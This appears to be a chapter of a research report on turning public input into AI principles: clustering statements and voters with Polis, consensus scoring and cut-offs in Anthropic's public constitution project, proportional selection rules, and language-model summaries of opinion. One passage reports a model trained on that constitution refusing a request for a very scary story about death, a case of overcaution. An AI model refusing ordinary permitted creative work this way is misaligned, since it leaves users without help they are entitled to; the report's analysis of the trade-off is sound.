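After merging, a project may still have hundreds of different statements from people who disagree with one another. Public-input projects cluster the statements by meaning, which determines the topics, and cluster the participants by their votes, which determines whose agreement a statement needs.

The statements "The AI should discuss politics freely" and "The AI should refuse to discuss politics" share a topic, so software that compares meanings would probably group them together, even though the people who agree with each would probably end up in different opinion groups.

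Anthropic's project used software to cluster participants but not statements. Polis never analyzes the wording of a statement, and Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) note in *Polis* that the same method could work on pictures or sound. A project that collects long answers and no votes, like Anthropic's 81,000 interviews, has only the text to sort.

### Sorting statements by meaning

Software first turns each statement into an embedding, as it does when looking for duplicates, and then groups statements whose embeddings are close together. The most common method is k-means, in which the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The software places k centers among the statements, assigns each statement to its nearest center and moves each center to the average position of its statements. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The aim is to minimize

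total = sum over all statements of (distance from the statement to its cluster's center)².

Adding clusters can always make this total smaller, so analysts cannot choose the number of clusters by minimizing it. They commonly use the elbow method instead, plotting the total against k and picking the point where the curve starts to flatten. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025), a study of what people reveal to humans and machines, used this method on embeddings of 384 numbers each. The researchers then asked a language model to name each cluster using only the responses nearest its center, so responses near the edge had no influence on the name.

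Other researchers choose a number of clusters that seems reasonable. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) used 12 clusters for slogans and 15 for ideas about how to use an object, and warned against treating either as the true number of categories. BCause, a discussion platform described in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026), lets readers switch between two and eight clusters, which at least makes it obvious that the topics depend on a setting.

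Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN group statements that lie in crowded regions and leave the statements between those regions unassigned. The analyst chooses the smallest number of statements that can count as a cluster, rather than the number of clusters, k.

Both methods handle rare ideas badly. K-means assigns every statement to a cluster, so a lone request for an AI to protect endangered languages might end up under "translation" and be overlooked. A density-based method would probably leave it unclustered. BERTopic, a popular tool that uses HDBSCAN, puts unclustered statements in topic "−1", which *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) describes as a sign that the tool found no meaningful topic for them. In a public consultation, these statements could include the ideas that organizers had not thought of, so a person should read them.

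A minimum cluster size can also exclude ideas that many people share. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) sorted 270,926 Reddit documents about AI in education and required at least 541 documents per cluster, or 0.2 percent of the total. At that rate, about 160 of Anthropic's 81,000 interviewees would have to raise an idea before it could form a cluster.

### How stable the topics are

Many clustering methods start from random positions, so running one twice can produce different topics. *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models* (2024) tested this on 38,000 Twitter biographies, which are about as short as Polis statements. The researchers ran three methods from 50 random starts each and compared the results using a measure similar to the adjusted Rand index, where 1 again means identical groupings. The average was 0.79 for embeddings from a language model,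 0.91 for an older kind of embedding, and 0.25 for LDA, which finds topics from words that tend to occur together. The older embeddings were not necessarily better, because a stable method can still produce poor topics every time.

*TriTopic* (2026) reports an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs of standard tools. The paper proposes a rival tool, which creates an incentive to emphasize the problem, but the figure is close to the 0.79 for Twitter biographies.

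Tiny differences in the embeddings can also change the number of clusters. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), a study of the brands that chatbots recommend, embedded the same 292 answers twice. The two sets of embeddings were almost identical, with a median similarity of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.97, but the second produced five clusters instead of four. Blank answers also have to be removed before clustering, because when the study left in 136 of them, they formed three clusters of their own.

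Changing the embedding model usually means changing the clustering settings too. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) used three embedding models, and the researchers chose the settings separately for each one and again whenever the set of texts changed. Settings that worked for one consultation may therefore not suit the next.

Broad findings tend to hold up better under these changes than details do. The main results of *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* held with two other embedding models. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) used text to form groups whose employment patterns differed more than chance would predict at every number of clusters tried, from two to ten, but the best method for forming the groups changed with the number of clusters.

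The details matter in public-input projects because each topic may become a principle. None of these studies clustered opinions about AI behavior, so a project would have to test its own topics. Fixing the random start, as the self-disclosure study did, lets others reproduce a result but does not show whether a different start would have changed it. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) compared its topics with those from five other random starts and identified any that did not reappear. A project could do the same before writing a principle from a topic.

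There may also be no single correct way to group the statements. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical answers from AI models, describes the clustering of open-ended responses as "inherently underdetermined", since several groupings can be valid. Someone could reasonably group requests about medical advice by subject, with other health questions, or by value, with other requests for caution. Grouping by value would usually be more useful to organizers who want principles, but embeddings do not reliably separate values from subjects.

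### How Polis groups participants

Polis starts with a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0, and drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. Each remaining participant is a point in a space with one dimension per statement, which meant 275 dimensions in Anthropic's project.

Principal components analysis (PCA) reduces these to two. It finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most. A participant's position along each direction is a weighted sum of their votes:

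position = sum over all statements of weight × (vote − average vote on that statement).

Statements that divide people in the same way get large weights, so two people who disagree about several of them are far apart on the resulting map.

The map leaves out most of the variation in the votes. Small and colleagues describe a 2015 consultation in Taiwan about the ride-hailing company Uber, with 1,238 participants and 98 statements after cleaning. The map's first direction separated Uber's supporters from its opponents and accounted for 22 percent of the variation. The second accounted for 6.2 percent and seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation. The other 72 percent, which would have included both random noise and real disagreements, did not affect the groups.

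Polis then applies k-means to the map. To save computing time, it first forms 100 small clusters and then combines them into between two and five opinion groups. It chooses the number with the highest silhouette coefficient, which measures how well separated the groups are. For each point, the coefficient is

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

where a is the average distance to the other members of its own group and b is the average distance to members of the nearest other group. To stop the display from changing constantly, a new number of groups has to come out best four times in a row before Polis adopts it.

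### Filling in the missing votes

In Anthropic's project, 1,002 people could each have voted on 275 statements, for a total of 275,550 possible votes. They cast 38,252, so about 86 percent of the possible votes were missing.

Polis fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. If eight of ten voters agreed, one disagreed and one passed, the average is 0.7, and everyone who did not see the statement gets a 0.7. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, calls this method potentially crude and questions whether a democratic process should assign people opinions they never expressed.

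The filled-in votes have a less obvious effect on the map. Since they equal the average, they add nothing to a participant's position, and people who cast few votes end up near the middle as if they were moderates. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each position by

√(number of statements / number the participant voted on).

With 275 statements, the factor is about 2.7 for someone who voted on 38 and 6.3 for someone who voted on seven, so a few votes can place a person far from the middle. Small and colleagues call the correction "somewhat ad hoc". They also reported a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as if the participant had voted on them. If the bug was still present in 2023, the 852 removed statements would have reduced both factors to about 1.1, leaving people with few votes near the middle.

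The gaps are not random either, because Polis chooses which statements to show. Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) uses the source code to work out how the software was meant to choose them between 2018 and 2025. If the first ten voters all agreed with one statement and all disagreed with another, the popular one was 121 times as likely to be shown next, other things being equal. The average that fills the gaps for an unpopular statement may therefore come from only a few early voters.

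### Do the groups reflect real divisions?

Polis always sorts participants into at least two opinion groups, so the two groups in Anthropic's project do not show that Americans were divided about chatbots. The software would have split participants even if they had held much the same views. Gelauff found that Polis produced two groups in 85 of 114 conversations, or 75 percent.

Most of the votes in Anthropic's project point to mild disagreement. Huang and colleagues calculated a polarization score for each statement, which is 0 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees and 1 when equal numbers agree and disagree. The median was 0.25, which could mean, for example, that 85 percent agreed, 10 percent disagreed and 5 percent passed. Shuffling the votes on each statement among the people who voted on it, then clustering them again, could test whether the groups were real. If the shuffled votes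 produced groups that were just as well separated, the original groups would mean little.

It is also unclear exactly who was in the groups. The published chart shows 708 people in one group and 386 in the other, for a total 92 higher than the paper's count of participants. If the extra 92 include people the researchers removed as invalid participants, those people helped define the groups in the chart.

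Gelauff's study of 119 conversations is the most extensive published test of Polis groupings. Different random starts gave identical results in 97.8 percent of cases. However, Polis updates the groups as votes arrive, and each update begins from the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order of the votes. When Gelauff clustered only the final votes, keeping the other settings the same, the number of groups rose in 33 of 112 conversations and fell in nine. Gelauff also could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported data.

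The recalculated groups come from the same votes and an equally defensible procedure, so a project should not treat the number of groups Polis reports as a fact about the public. Gelauff acknowledges that the recalculated groups are not necessarily better, but recommends that organizers do their own analysis after voting closes.

Other criticisms concern the choice of methods. Grossi points out that PCA was not designed for agree-or-disagree data and that k-means can leave some people far from the center of their own group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* concedes that there is no single right way to find groups and that k-means can detect only a limited range of patterns. It defends k-means as predictable and easy to interpret, which is an advantage when participants have to trust the result.

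### Group-aware consensus

Opinion groups matter because Polis uses them to score statements. Group-aware consensus multiplies a statement's estimated agreement rates across all the groups:

consensus = (rate in group 1) × (rate in group 2) × … × (rate in the last group),

where

rate = (number who agreed + 1) / (number who voted + 2).

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted and stop a few early votes from producing an extreme score. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

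Suppose a statement has 85 percent support in every group. The more groups there are, the lower it scores:

| Opinion groups | Score with 85% support in each | Support needed in each to score 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 94% |

Scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation whose 104 online voters fell into five groups. A fixed cut-off that was moderate in Anthropic's project would have been very strict there. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking the statements instead.

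Ranking does not solve the whole problem, because the number of groups can also change the order. In this invented example, statement X is very popular in group A and less so in group B, while statement Y is equally popular in both. The software then divides B into two equal halves, and nobody changes their vote:

| | Group A | Group B | Score with two groups | First half of B | Second half of B | Score with three groups |
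|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement X** | 95% | 75% | 0.713 | 95% | 55% | 0.496 |
| **Statement Y** | 84% | 84% | 0.706 | 84% | 84% | 0.593 |

X scores slightly higher than Y with two groups and much lower with three. X's score falls partly because dividing B exposes a disagreement that B's average had hidden, which is arguably an improvement. But most of the fall is less defensible, and occurs because B now supplies two of the three numbers being multiplied, so its members' doubts count twice. Even if both halves of B had supported X at 75 percent, X's score would have fallen to 0.534, still below Y's. Splitting B at random could therefore reverse the ranking.

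The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* warns that the score "can vary significantly" depending on how participants are grouped. One remedy would be to weight each group's rate by the group's size, so that arbitrary splits made no difference. But small groups would then lose most of their power to block a statement, and giving them that power is the main purpose of the score.

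Small gaps between scores may also be due to chance. The average statement in Anthropic's project received 139 votes, or about 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller one if people in both voted at the same rate. A statement with that many votes and 85 percent support in each group would score 0.72, with a margin of error of about 0.1. The two-group scores for X and Y would be far too close to rank with that many votes.

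### Choosing the groups in advance

Organizers can also define the groups themselves. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* suggests defining them by people's responses to a few hand-picked statements. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) used demographic groups in a project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, where the most important division was clear from the start. Each of the final joint statements had at least 84 percent support on every side.

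Konya and colleagues scored statements by their agreement rate in the least supportive group instead of multiplying the rates. Under this rule, Y beats X in the example above whether there are two groups or three, and splitting a group whose members all vote alike has no effect. But one group can decide the outcome. The researchers had also divided people by characteristics such as age, gender and religiosity, and used software to predict missing votes. A wrong prediction about one small subgroup could have excluded a statement that united Israelis and Palestinians. To reduce this risk, they also accepted statements that did well under a second method, adapted from the one the social media platform X uses to select fact-checking notes.

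Choosing groups in advance works best when organizers know which divisions matter, but they may not know this for AI behavior. Differences over whether a chatbot should be warm or strictly factual, for example, might not follow age, income or politics. The best argument for clustering people by their votes is that it can reveal unexpected divisions like this.

### Whom the score protects

If organizers rank statements by overall support, a slim majority can fill the whole list. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) gives the example of 51 percent of participants agreeing with one set of statements and 49 percent with another, so that only the majority's set appears. Group-aware consensus prevents this if the software finds the two groups, because statements favored by only one side score close to zero. The minority can then block the majority's statements but still can't get its own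 onto the list.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, warn that consensus-seeking methods may erase minority views in this way. They tested alternatives that guarantee some representation to any large enough set of people who share an opinion, without clustering participants first. There is some evidence that participants prefer this approach. Gelauff cites a randomized trial by Venkat (2024) in which people felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by one from Polis. Still, a summary can include two opposing views, while training a model on opposing principles would give it contradictory instructions. A veto is also easier to justify for rules that apply to everyone than for a summary.

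The veto protects only groups that the software finds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants are blind, and all of them reject the statement "The AI should answer with pictures whenever it can", which everyone else supports. They vote like other participants on most other statements, so the software splits them evenly between two opinion groups. Agreement is 95 percent in each group, and the statement scores 0.90. If the software had put the 50 in their own group and seven of them had voted on the statement, the statement would have scored about 0.11.

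Polis is unlikely to find such a group, because its map keeps only the two widest patterns of disagreement and this minority differs from everyone else on one subject. Organizers could check for this problem by asking participants whether they have a disability and looking at those people's votes separately. At the rate of voting in Anthropic's project, only about seven of the 50 would have seen the statement, so organizers would also need to show statements about accessibility to more participants with disabilities.

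## Choosing which statements to keep

Once participants have voted, organizers need a rule for deciding which statements to keep, and different rules can produce different principles from the same votes. Organizers can choose the statements with the most support overall, the widest agreement across groups or the highest average rating. They can also use proportional representation, which gives each sizable group a share of the list.

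### Whom each rule favors

Suppose 100 people belong to two opinion groups, A with 60 members and B with 40. They vote on three invented statements and also rate each one from −10 to 10:

| Statement | Support in A | Support in B | Overall support | Group rates multiplied | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should give its own opinion when asked" | 100% | 50% | **80%** | 0.50 | 3.0 |
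| "The AI should keep its answers short" | 75% | 75% | 75% | **0.56** | 2.5 |
| "The AI should never joke about religion" | 30% | 100% | 58% | 0.30 | **4.8** |

If the list has room for only one statement, each rule selects a different one. Ranking by overall support favors the larger group, so the AI gives its opinion even though half of group B doesn't want it to. Multiplying the groups' rates favors mild statements, because strong opposition in either group lowers the score.

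Averaging ratings gives more weight to people with strong feelings. In this example, supporters of the rule about religion rate it 9 and everyone else rates it −1, while opinions on the other two statements are milder. Ratings can show how much people care, which votes can't, but they give more influence to anyone who habitually uses the ends of the scale. Polis doesn't collect ratings. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave all statements equal weight even though people probably cared about some more than others.

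Proportional representation applies to the whole list, not to single statements. On a list of five statements, group B's 40 members would be entitled to about two.

### How Anthropic arrived at its cut-off

In Anthropic's 2023 project, the researchers ranked 275 statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the agreement rates of the two opinion groups. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The team worked down the ranking until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was therefore 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85 percent support in both groups.

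Huang and colleagues point out that there was no "true" threshold. Besides reducing the risk to training, matching the company's number of ideas made the two constitutions easier to compare. It also left the team little room to adjust the threshold to include a favorite statement, although counting distinct ideas still took judgment.

But this made the cut-off depend on how many ideas company staff had written. If they had written 60 instead of 95, the team would have left out dozens of popular public statements. The cut-off also depended on how much participants repeated one another. Statements that repeated an idea already on the list didn't add to the count, so more repetition let the team go further down the ranking.

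The core rubrics in OpenAI's project are also limited to four items per prompt. The alternative is to set a level of support before the vote, such as 80 percent in every group, and keep every statement that reaches it. This threshold is easier to justify to participants, but the developer can't know in advance how long the list will be.

Huang and colleagues give a few examples of statements that were excluded. "AI should have emotion" and "AI should not give advice" had little support overall, as did a statement against training AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Two opposing seed statements written by the organizers, one about the common good and the other about individual liberty, were excluded because the opinion groups disagreed about them. The paper gives no example of a participant's statement that was excluded for this reason.

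The final list also omits seed statements about supporting democracy, protecting free speech and respecting non-Western perspectives, which presumably fell below the cutoff too. None of the published examples is identified as a near miss, although near misses would be the best evidence of how much the exact cutoff mattered.

### Sampling error near the line

The average statement received 139 votes. Suppose half came from each opinion group and 85 percent of the voters in each group agreed. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is approximately

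√(p₂² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₁² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' agreement rates and n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of votes. With rates of 0.85 and 69.5 votes per group, the standard error is about 0.05.

The cut-off was only 0.023 above the median, which is less than half a standard error. Judging by the researchers' merging table, about 113 statements cleared the cut-off, so roughly 25 scored between the median and the cut-off. The votes can't reliably distinguish those 25 from the statements just above the cut-off. A statement with a true score of 0.70 had about a one in three chance of being kept, while one with a true score of 0.75 had about a 30 percent chance of being dropped.

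This calculation assumes equal groups, an average number of votes, and voters who were a random sample of their group. It also treats the grouping as certain. The real groups were unequal, which raises the standard error slightly, and Polis did not choose at random which statements to show. The number of votes also varied widely. The standard error falls to 0.03 for a statement with 386 votes, the average for a seed statement, and rises to about 0.10 for one with 40.

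Statements submitted late were also at a disadvantage, because Polis lowers high scores that are based on few votes. A statement with four votes from each group, all in favor, would score only 0.69 and miss the cut-off.

A second round of voting on the borderline statements would make their scores more precise. Halving the standard error takes four times as many votes, so 50 borderline statements would need about 21,000 more, or 21 from each participant. Huang and colleagues also considered weighting each principle by its score during training. Statements scoring 0.72 and 0.73 would then have almost the same influence, whereas a cutoff between them would give the lower one none.

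### Justified representation

Researchers who study voting rules have developed standards for judging a list as a whole. One of the simplest is justified representation. If 100 people share a list of five statements, any 20 of them are a fifth of the participants, enough to deserve one of the five places. If all 20 agree with the same statement, the list must include something that at least one of them agrees with. More generally, with n people and k places, the standard applies to any group of at least n/k people who all agree with the same statement.

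Suppose 80 of the 100 people support the same ten statements about making the AI chatty and opinionated. The other 20 reject all ten but support four statements about keeping the AI out of politics. Choosing by overall support fills all five places with statements the 80 support, which fails justified representation. Giving one of the places to a statement the 20 support fixes this.

The standard is weak in two ways. If one of the 20 also likes a chatty AI, the remaining 19 are too few to have a claim, and their view can be left off the list. The standard also sets no upper limit on a group's share. A list with one statement from the 80 and four from the 20 would pass, giving a fifth of the people four-fifths of the places. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) similarly warn that a list could give equal space to a common opinion and its much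 rarer opposite, which would mislead readers about public opinion.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes balanced justified representation to prevent this. It must be possible to match each person to one statement, spreading people as evenly as possible across the statements, so that no group of n/k people would all prefer the same alternative to the statements they were matched with. In the lopsided list, only 20 of the 80 can be matched to the chatty statement. The other 60 are left with statements they reject, although they all support another statement that isn't on the list. Only a list with four statements from the 80 and one from the 20 meets the requirement.

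Fish and colleagues tried this approach on abortion policy. They used a language model to turn the opinions of 100 Americans into five statements, then asked a new sample of 100 people to rate them. After the researchers matched 20 people to each statement, 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A baseline list did nearly as well, with 78.

### How the rules compare in practice

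Two studies compared rules for selecting statements, using data from Americans discussing protests on Remesh, a platform where people answer questions in their own words and vote on other people's answers. Both studies counted people as unrepresented if they agreed with none of the selected statements. Grossi treats giving everyone at least one statement they agree with as a different goal from proportionality, since a list can do this and still give one group far too much space.

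Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, selected eight answers to each of ten questions. They applied three scoring rules, first alone and then with a requirement to satisfy justified representation:

| Scoring rule | Unrepresented, rule alone | Unrepresented, with requirement | Questions where the rule alone passed |
|---|---|---|---|
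| Most people agree | 18% | 5% | 3 of 10 |
| Highest agreement in the least supportive political group | 15% | 4% | 5 of 10 |
| Software's rating of the text for qualities such as respect and reasoning | 4% | 2% | 10 of 10 |

Agreement across political groups left out almost as many people as popularity did. The groups were left, center and right, so the rule could leave out people who differed in other ways. The software did best even though it did not use the votes. Revel and colleagues suggest that qualities such as respect may appeal to a wider range of people, but the result may also reflect how Remesh predicted missing votes.

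The requirement lowered the selected answers' total score by only about 5 percent under the popularity rule and 6 percent under the cross-group rule, and satisfying it never took more than two of the eight places. In theory the reduction could be much larger, but it is limited if people fall into g groups, each with at least one statement that all its members support. In that case, with k places to fill, the best unrestricted score is at most k/(k − g) times the best score under the requirement. With two such groups and 75 places, the difference is less than 3 percent.

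In February 2026, Hafid and colleagues compared more rules on six of the Remesh questions, each with 105 to 307 participants. On two controversial questions, five randomly chosen answers left more than 20 percent of people unrepresented. The proportional rules did best when the list had only two or three answers. Choosing the most popular answers did no better than choosing at random, probably because popular answers tend to please the same people. Choosing answers by agreement across political groups did better than either of these but worse than the proportional rules.

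No rule did best on every measure. The cross-group rule was best at finding an answer that every political group could accept. On longer lists, a rule that maximized variety sometimes represented more people than the proportional rules did. The researchers' own rule, which combines balanced representation with a preference for dissimilar answers, offered the best compromise on short lists. They found similar patterns in British data that had no missing votes but came from groups of only five people.

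All the rules did better on the other four questions, where most people agreed with most answers. Anthropic's project looks more like those four because its participants were rarely divided. A different rule might therefore have changed its constitution less than the results on the controversial questions suggest.

Organizers can also audit a list that someone has already chosen. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 sessions, four of them about AI, in which members of the public submitted questions for a panel of experts and a moderator chose which to ask. For each list, the paper identified the largest group that one particular unasked question would have served better, then divided that group's size by n/k. A result above 1 means the list fails justified representation.

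The moderators' lists failed in six of the 12 sessions. The worst, from a 2023 session on chatbots, scored 2.23, meaning about 60 of the 293 submitted questions were closer to one unasked question than to anything on the list. Lists chosen by software scored between 0.24 and 0.53, but the software was designed to minimize this score. De and colleagues had no votes, so they estimated preferences by comparing embeddings of the questions. Embeddings capture topics better than positions, so the audit may count people as represented by a question that implies the opposite of their view.

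The check is simpler with votes. For each rejected statement, an auditor counts the people who agreed with it but did not agree with any statement on the list. If the count reaches n/k, the list leaves out a group large enough to deserve a place on it.

### Consensus or proportionality for a single model

Proportional rules work well for summaries. Three of Fish and colleagues' five statements supported abortion rights, one opposed them and one took a middle position, so a reader can see roughly how opinion divides. But a model can't follow all five. If a developer trained it on the opposing statements, drawing principles at random as Anthropic did, one principle would favor an answer that another penalized. The labels would partly cancel out, and the model might learn either no clear position or the one that more statements supported.

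The principles in a constitution also affect people who voted against them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this point about Anthropic's project, where the chosen principles governed the model even when its users disagreed with them. Justified representation does not account for objections, so in the example of 100 people, 20 can secure a principle that keeps the AI out of politics even if the other 80 oppose it.

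Justified representation would also do little for minorities on a long list. With 1,002 participants and 75 places, as few as 14 people could claim a principle, but only if none of them agreed with anything already on the list. Almost everyone probably agreed with at least one of Anthropic's popular principles, such as the one about respect, so a blind person who strongly objected to a principle about answering with pictures would still count as represented.

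The main criticism of consensus rules is that they favor statements too vague to reject. The public constitution has four principles favoring the response that is "most worthwhile", the one that is "more convenient", the one that is "most acceptable" and the one with "the most good qualities". These make up 5 percent of the list and do little to help a model choose between two answers. But statements about access for people with disabilities and about resisting users' tricks also cleared the cut-off, and both are fairly specific. Organizers could remove much of the vagueness by testing whether each statement helps people choose between real answers.

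Consensus rules don't eliminate conflict either, because people can support two values without agreeing on which matters more. The public constitution favors both responses that follow the conversation "without filter" and those that are "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on this constitution refused. Huang and colleagues admit they left such trade-offs to the model and say future projects will need much more human input on them.

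For rules that apply to every user, requiring agreement across groups is the better choice, because it gives people who would live under a rule some power to stop it. Contested views can still influence the model through settings. If some people want an AI to discuss politics and others don't, the developer can choose a default and let users change it. Settings wouldn't work when one user's choice affects other people, such as whether the AI should help with something dangerous. In those cases, a proportional list would give whoever has to decide a record of the disagreement.

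### Judging the list as a whole

Scoring statements separately can also produce a poor combination. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compared two ways of choosing principles to predict people's preferences between answers. Picking the principles with the best individual scores produced several that were nearly identical, while picking them for how well they worked together produced principles that corrected one another's errors.

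People also judge a constitution differently from its parts. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), participants showed little preference between principles from two methods when they saw the principles one at a time, but when they saw whole constitutions, they preferred those from one method on every measure. The paper recommends that developers check a constitution with the people it affects before training a model on it. In Anthropic's project, participants voted on individual statements but never on the finished list.

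Organizers should publish their selection rule before voting starts, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) argue in *Rules Before Oracles* that any participant should also be able to recompute the selection. In tests with simulated voters, a public rule for choosing which arguments to show them covered nearly as many of the available reasons as the best possible selection. In the simplest version of the test, however, a random selection covered just as many.

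## Summarizing opinion with a language model

A team can spend weeks coding, merging and selecting answers, or it can paste them into a language model and ask for a summary of what people want. The model still treats some answers as equivalent and chooses which to mention, but it does so while writing and leaves no codebook, merging table or cut-off for anyone to inspect. Some governments already use models to analyze public consultations, and OpenAI has used one to propose rules from its participants' responses.

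### One pass or several stages

Suppose 100 people describe how an AI should answer medical questions. Sixty want it to tell users to see a doctor, 30 want a direct answer without that advice, and 10 want to know what to do when they can't get to a doctor. A model asked to summarize the answers in one sentence might write, "Participants want clear medical information, with encouragement to see a doctor where appropriate." Most of the 60 would probably accept this, but it hides their disagreement with the 30 and leaves out the 10. A reader can't tell whether the model missed the 10, counted them with another group, or left them out because there were so few.

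A staged process separates these decisions. The model proposes themes, people revise them, and the model then assigns every answer to one or more themes. Only after people have checked the assignments does anyone write the summary, in which each claim has a count and a link to its sources:

| Claim | Answers | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users to see a doctor | 60 | Answers 1, 4, 5 and 57 others |
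| Answer directly, without sending users to a doctor | 30 | Answers 2, 3, 9 and 27 others |
| Explain what to do when no doctor is available | 10 | Answers 7, 31 and 8 others |

This record makes omissions visible, because any answer without a theme is left over. Asking a model that summarizes in one pass to cite its sources is less useful, because a reader could check that the cited answers support each claim but would have to read all the uncited answers to find out what was missing.

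*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using movie reviews. Critics directly contradicted one another on at least one aspect of about 40 percent of the movies. In the staged version, a model reduced each review to positive or negative verdicts on seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. A formula then found the overall description that disagreed least with the reviews, and a model turned that description into prose. Weaker models scored about as well as stronger ones this way. When models instead read the reviews and resolved the disagreements themselves, some strong models, including GPT-5, also did reasonably well, but other models did much worse.

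A process that chooses which opinion to report before writing the summary can still lose a minority view. The simplest formula for making that choice picks the description with the smallest total difference from the reviews. If six critics praise the acting and four dislike it, praise conflicts with four reviews and criticism with six, so the formula selects praise and the summary omits the four critics' opinion. Because the formula is separate from the writing, though, anyone can read it and object, or ask for the summary to include the six-to-four split.

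### DeliberationBank

Members of the public can raise anything, unlike movie critics, who all judge the same few aspects. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested summaries of public opinion with the DeliberationBank dataset. They collected 3,000 written opinions by putting each of ten questions to a different group of 300 Americans. Five questions had two clear sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. The other five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

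Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions, and six new people judged each one, giving 4,500 judgments. Each judge first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. The models had not summarized the judges' opinions, so the ratings show how well a summary of other people's views also covered the judges' views.

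The researchers used 3,600 of the judgments to train a small language model to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its predictions for the remaining 900 correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. The best general-purpose model they tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached only about 0.20. Newer models may predict ratings better, but a project should compare any model's ratings with people's before relying on it to check a summary.

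The trained judge then scored summaries from 18 models. Their average scores across the four qualities ranged only from 0.55, for a very small model, to 0.62, for GPT-5 mini. Scores rose as the models received more opinions but leveled off at about 100. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to use larger sets of opinions. The first 100 answers may also already contain most of the common views. A view held by 1 percent of people has about a 37 percent chance of being missing from 100 random answers (0.99¹⁰⁰), so additional answers matter mainly for rare views, which barely affect an average score.

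Models also did worse when opinions were more varied. Summaries of opinions on whether being an internet influencer is a real profession scored below average, while those on tipping, where opinions were more alike, scored above average. Answers to an open question about how an AI should behave would probably be among the harder ones to summarize.

### Two definitions of a minority

To test whether summaries neglect minority opinions, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways.

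One method was to ask participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US and count everyone who said yes. The other used software to convert the answers into embeddings and flag the about 10 percent that were most isolated from similar answers. The software compared tariff answers only with others on the same side of the question, and answers about AI only with others on the same topic.

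These methods found very different people. One participant who claimed to hold a minority opinion was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, but many others had written the same thing. The software flagged someone who used AI for help brewing kombucha and who had not claimed to hold a minority opinion.

On each question, fewer than one in ten of the people who were in at least one group were in both. The published figures for tariffs imply that about 110 people considered themselves a minority, the software flagged 108, and 18 were in both groups. About 12 would have been in both by chance. The small overlap is understandable, since participants had not seen one another's answers and could only guess how unusual their own were.

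Neither definition covers the most obvious kind of minority, the smaller side in a disagreement. If 200 of 1,000 people support a policy for similar reasons, their answers are close together, so the software will not flag them. Many of the 200 may also believe that most people agree with them. The study therefore does not directly show whether summaries neglect the less popular side of an argument.

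### How large the gap is

Summaries represented both kinds of minority less well than everyone else. On the 0-to-1 scale, the gaps in how well summaries represented people's opinions were:

| Minority | Tariffs | How AI changed people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who said their opinion was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| People whose answers the software flagged | 0.03 | 0.04 |

When the researchers chose groups of the same size at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minorities does not explain the result. They also applied the software's definition to all ten original questions, with 300 opinions each, and found an average gap of 0.036.

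Under the researchers' conversion, one point on the judges' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the 0-to-1 scale. The gaps of 0.02 to 0.08 are therefore about 0.2 to 0.6 of a point, and the average of 0.036 is about 0.3. The difference is modest, but the largest gap is slightly bigger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

An average can also hide serious omissions. A gap of 0.036 could mean that summaries represented every minority opinion slightly less well, or that one minority opinion in ten lost three points because the summary left it out, while the other nine lost nothing. The second possibility is much worse for anyone writing principles, and the published averages don't show which happened.

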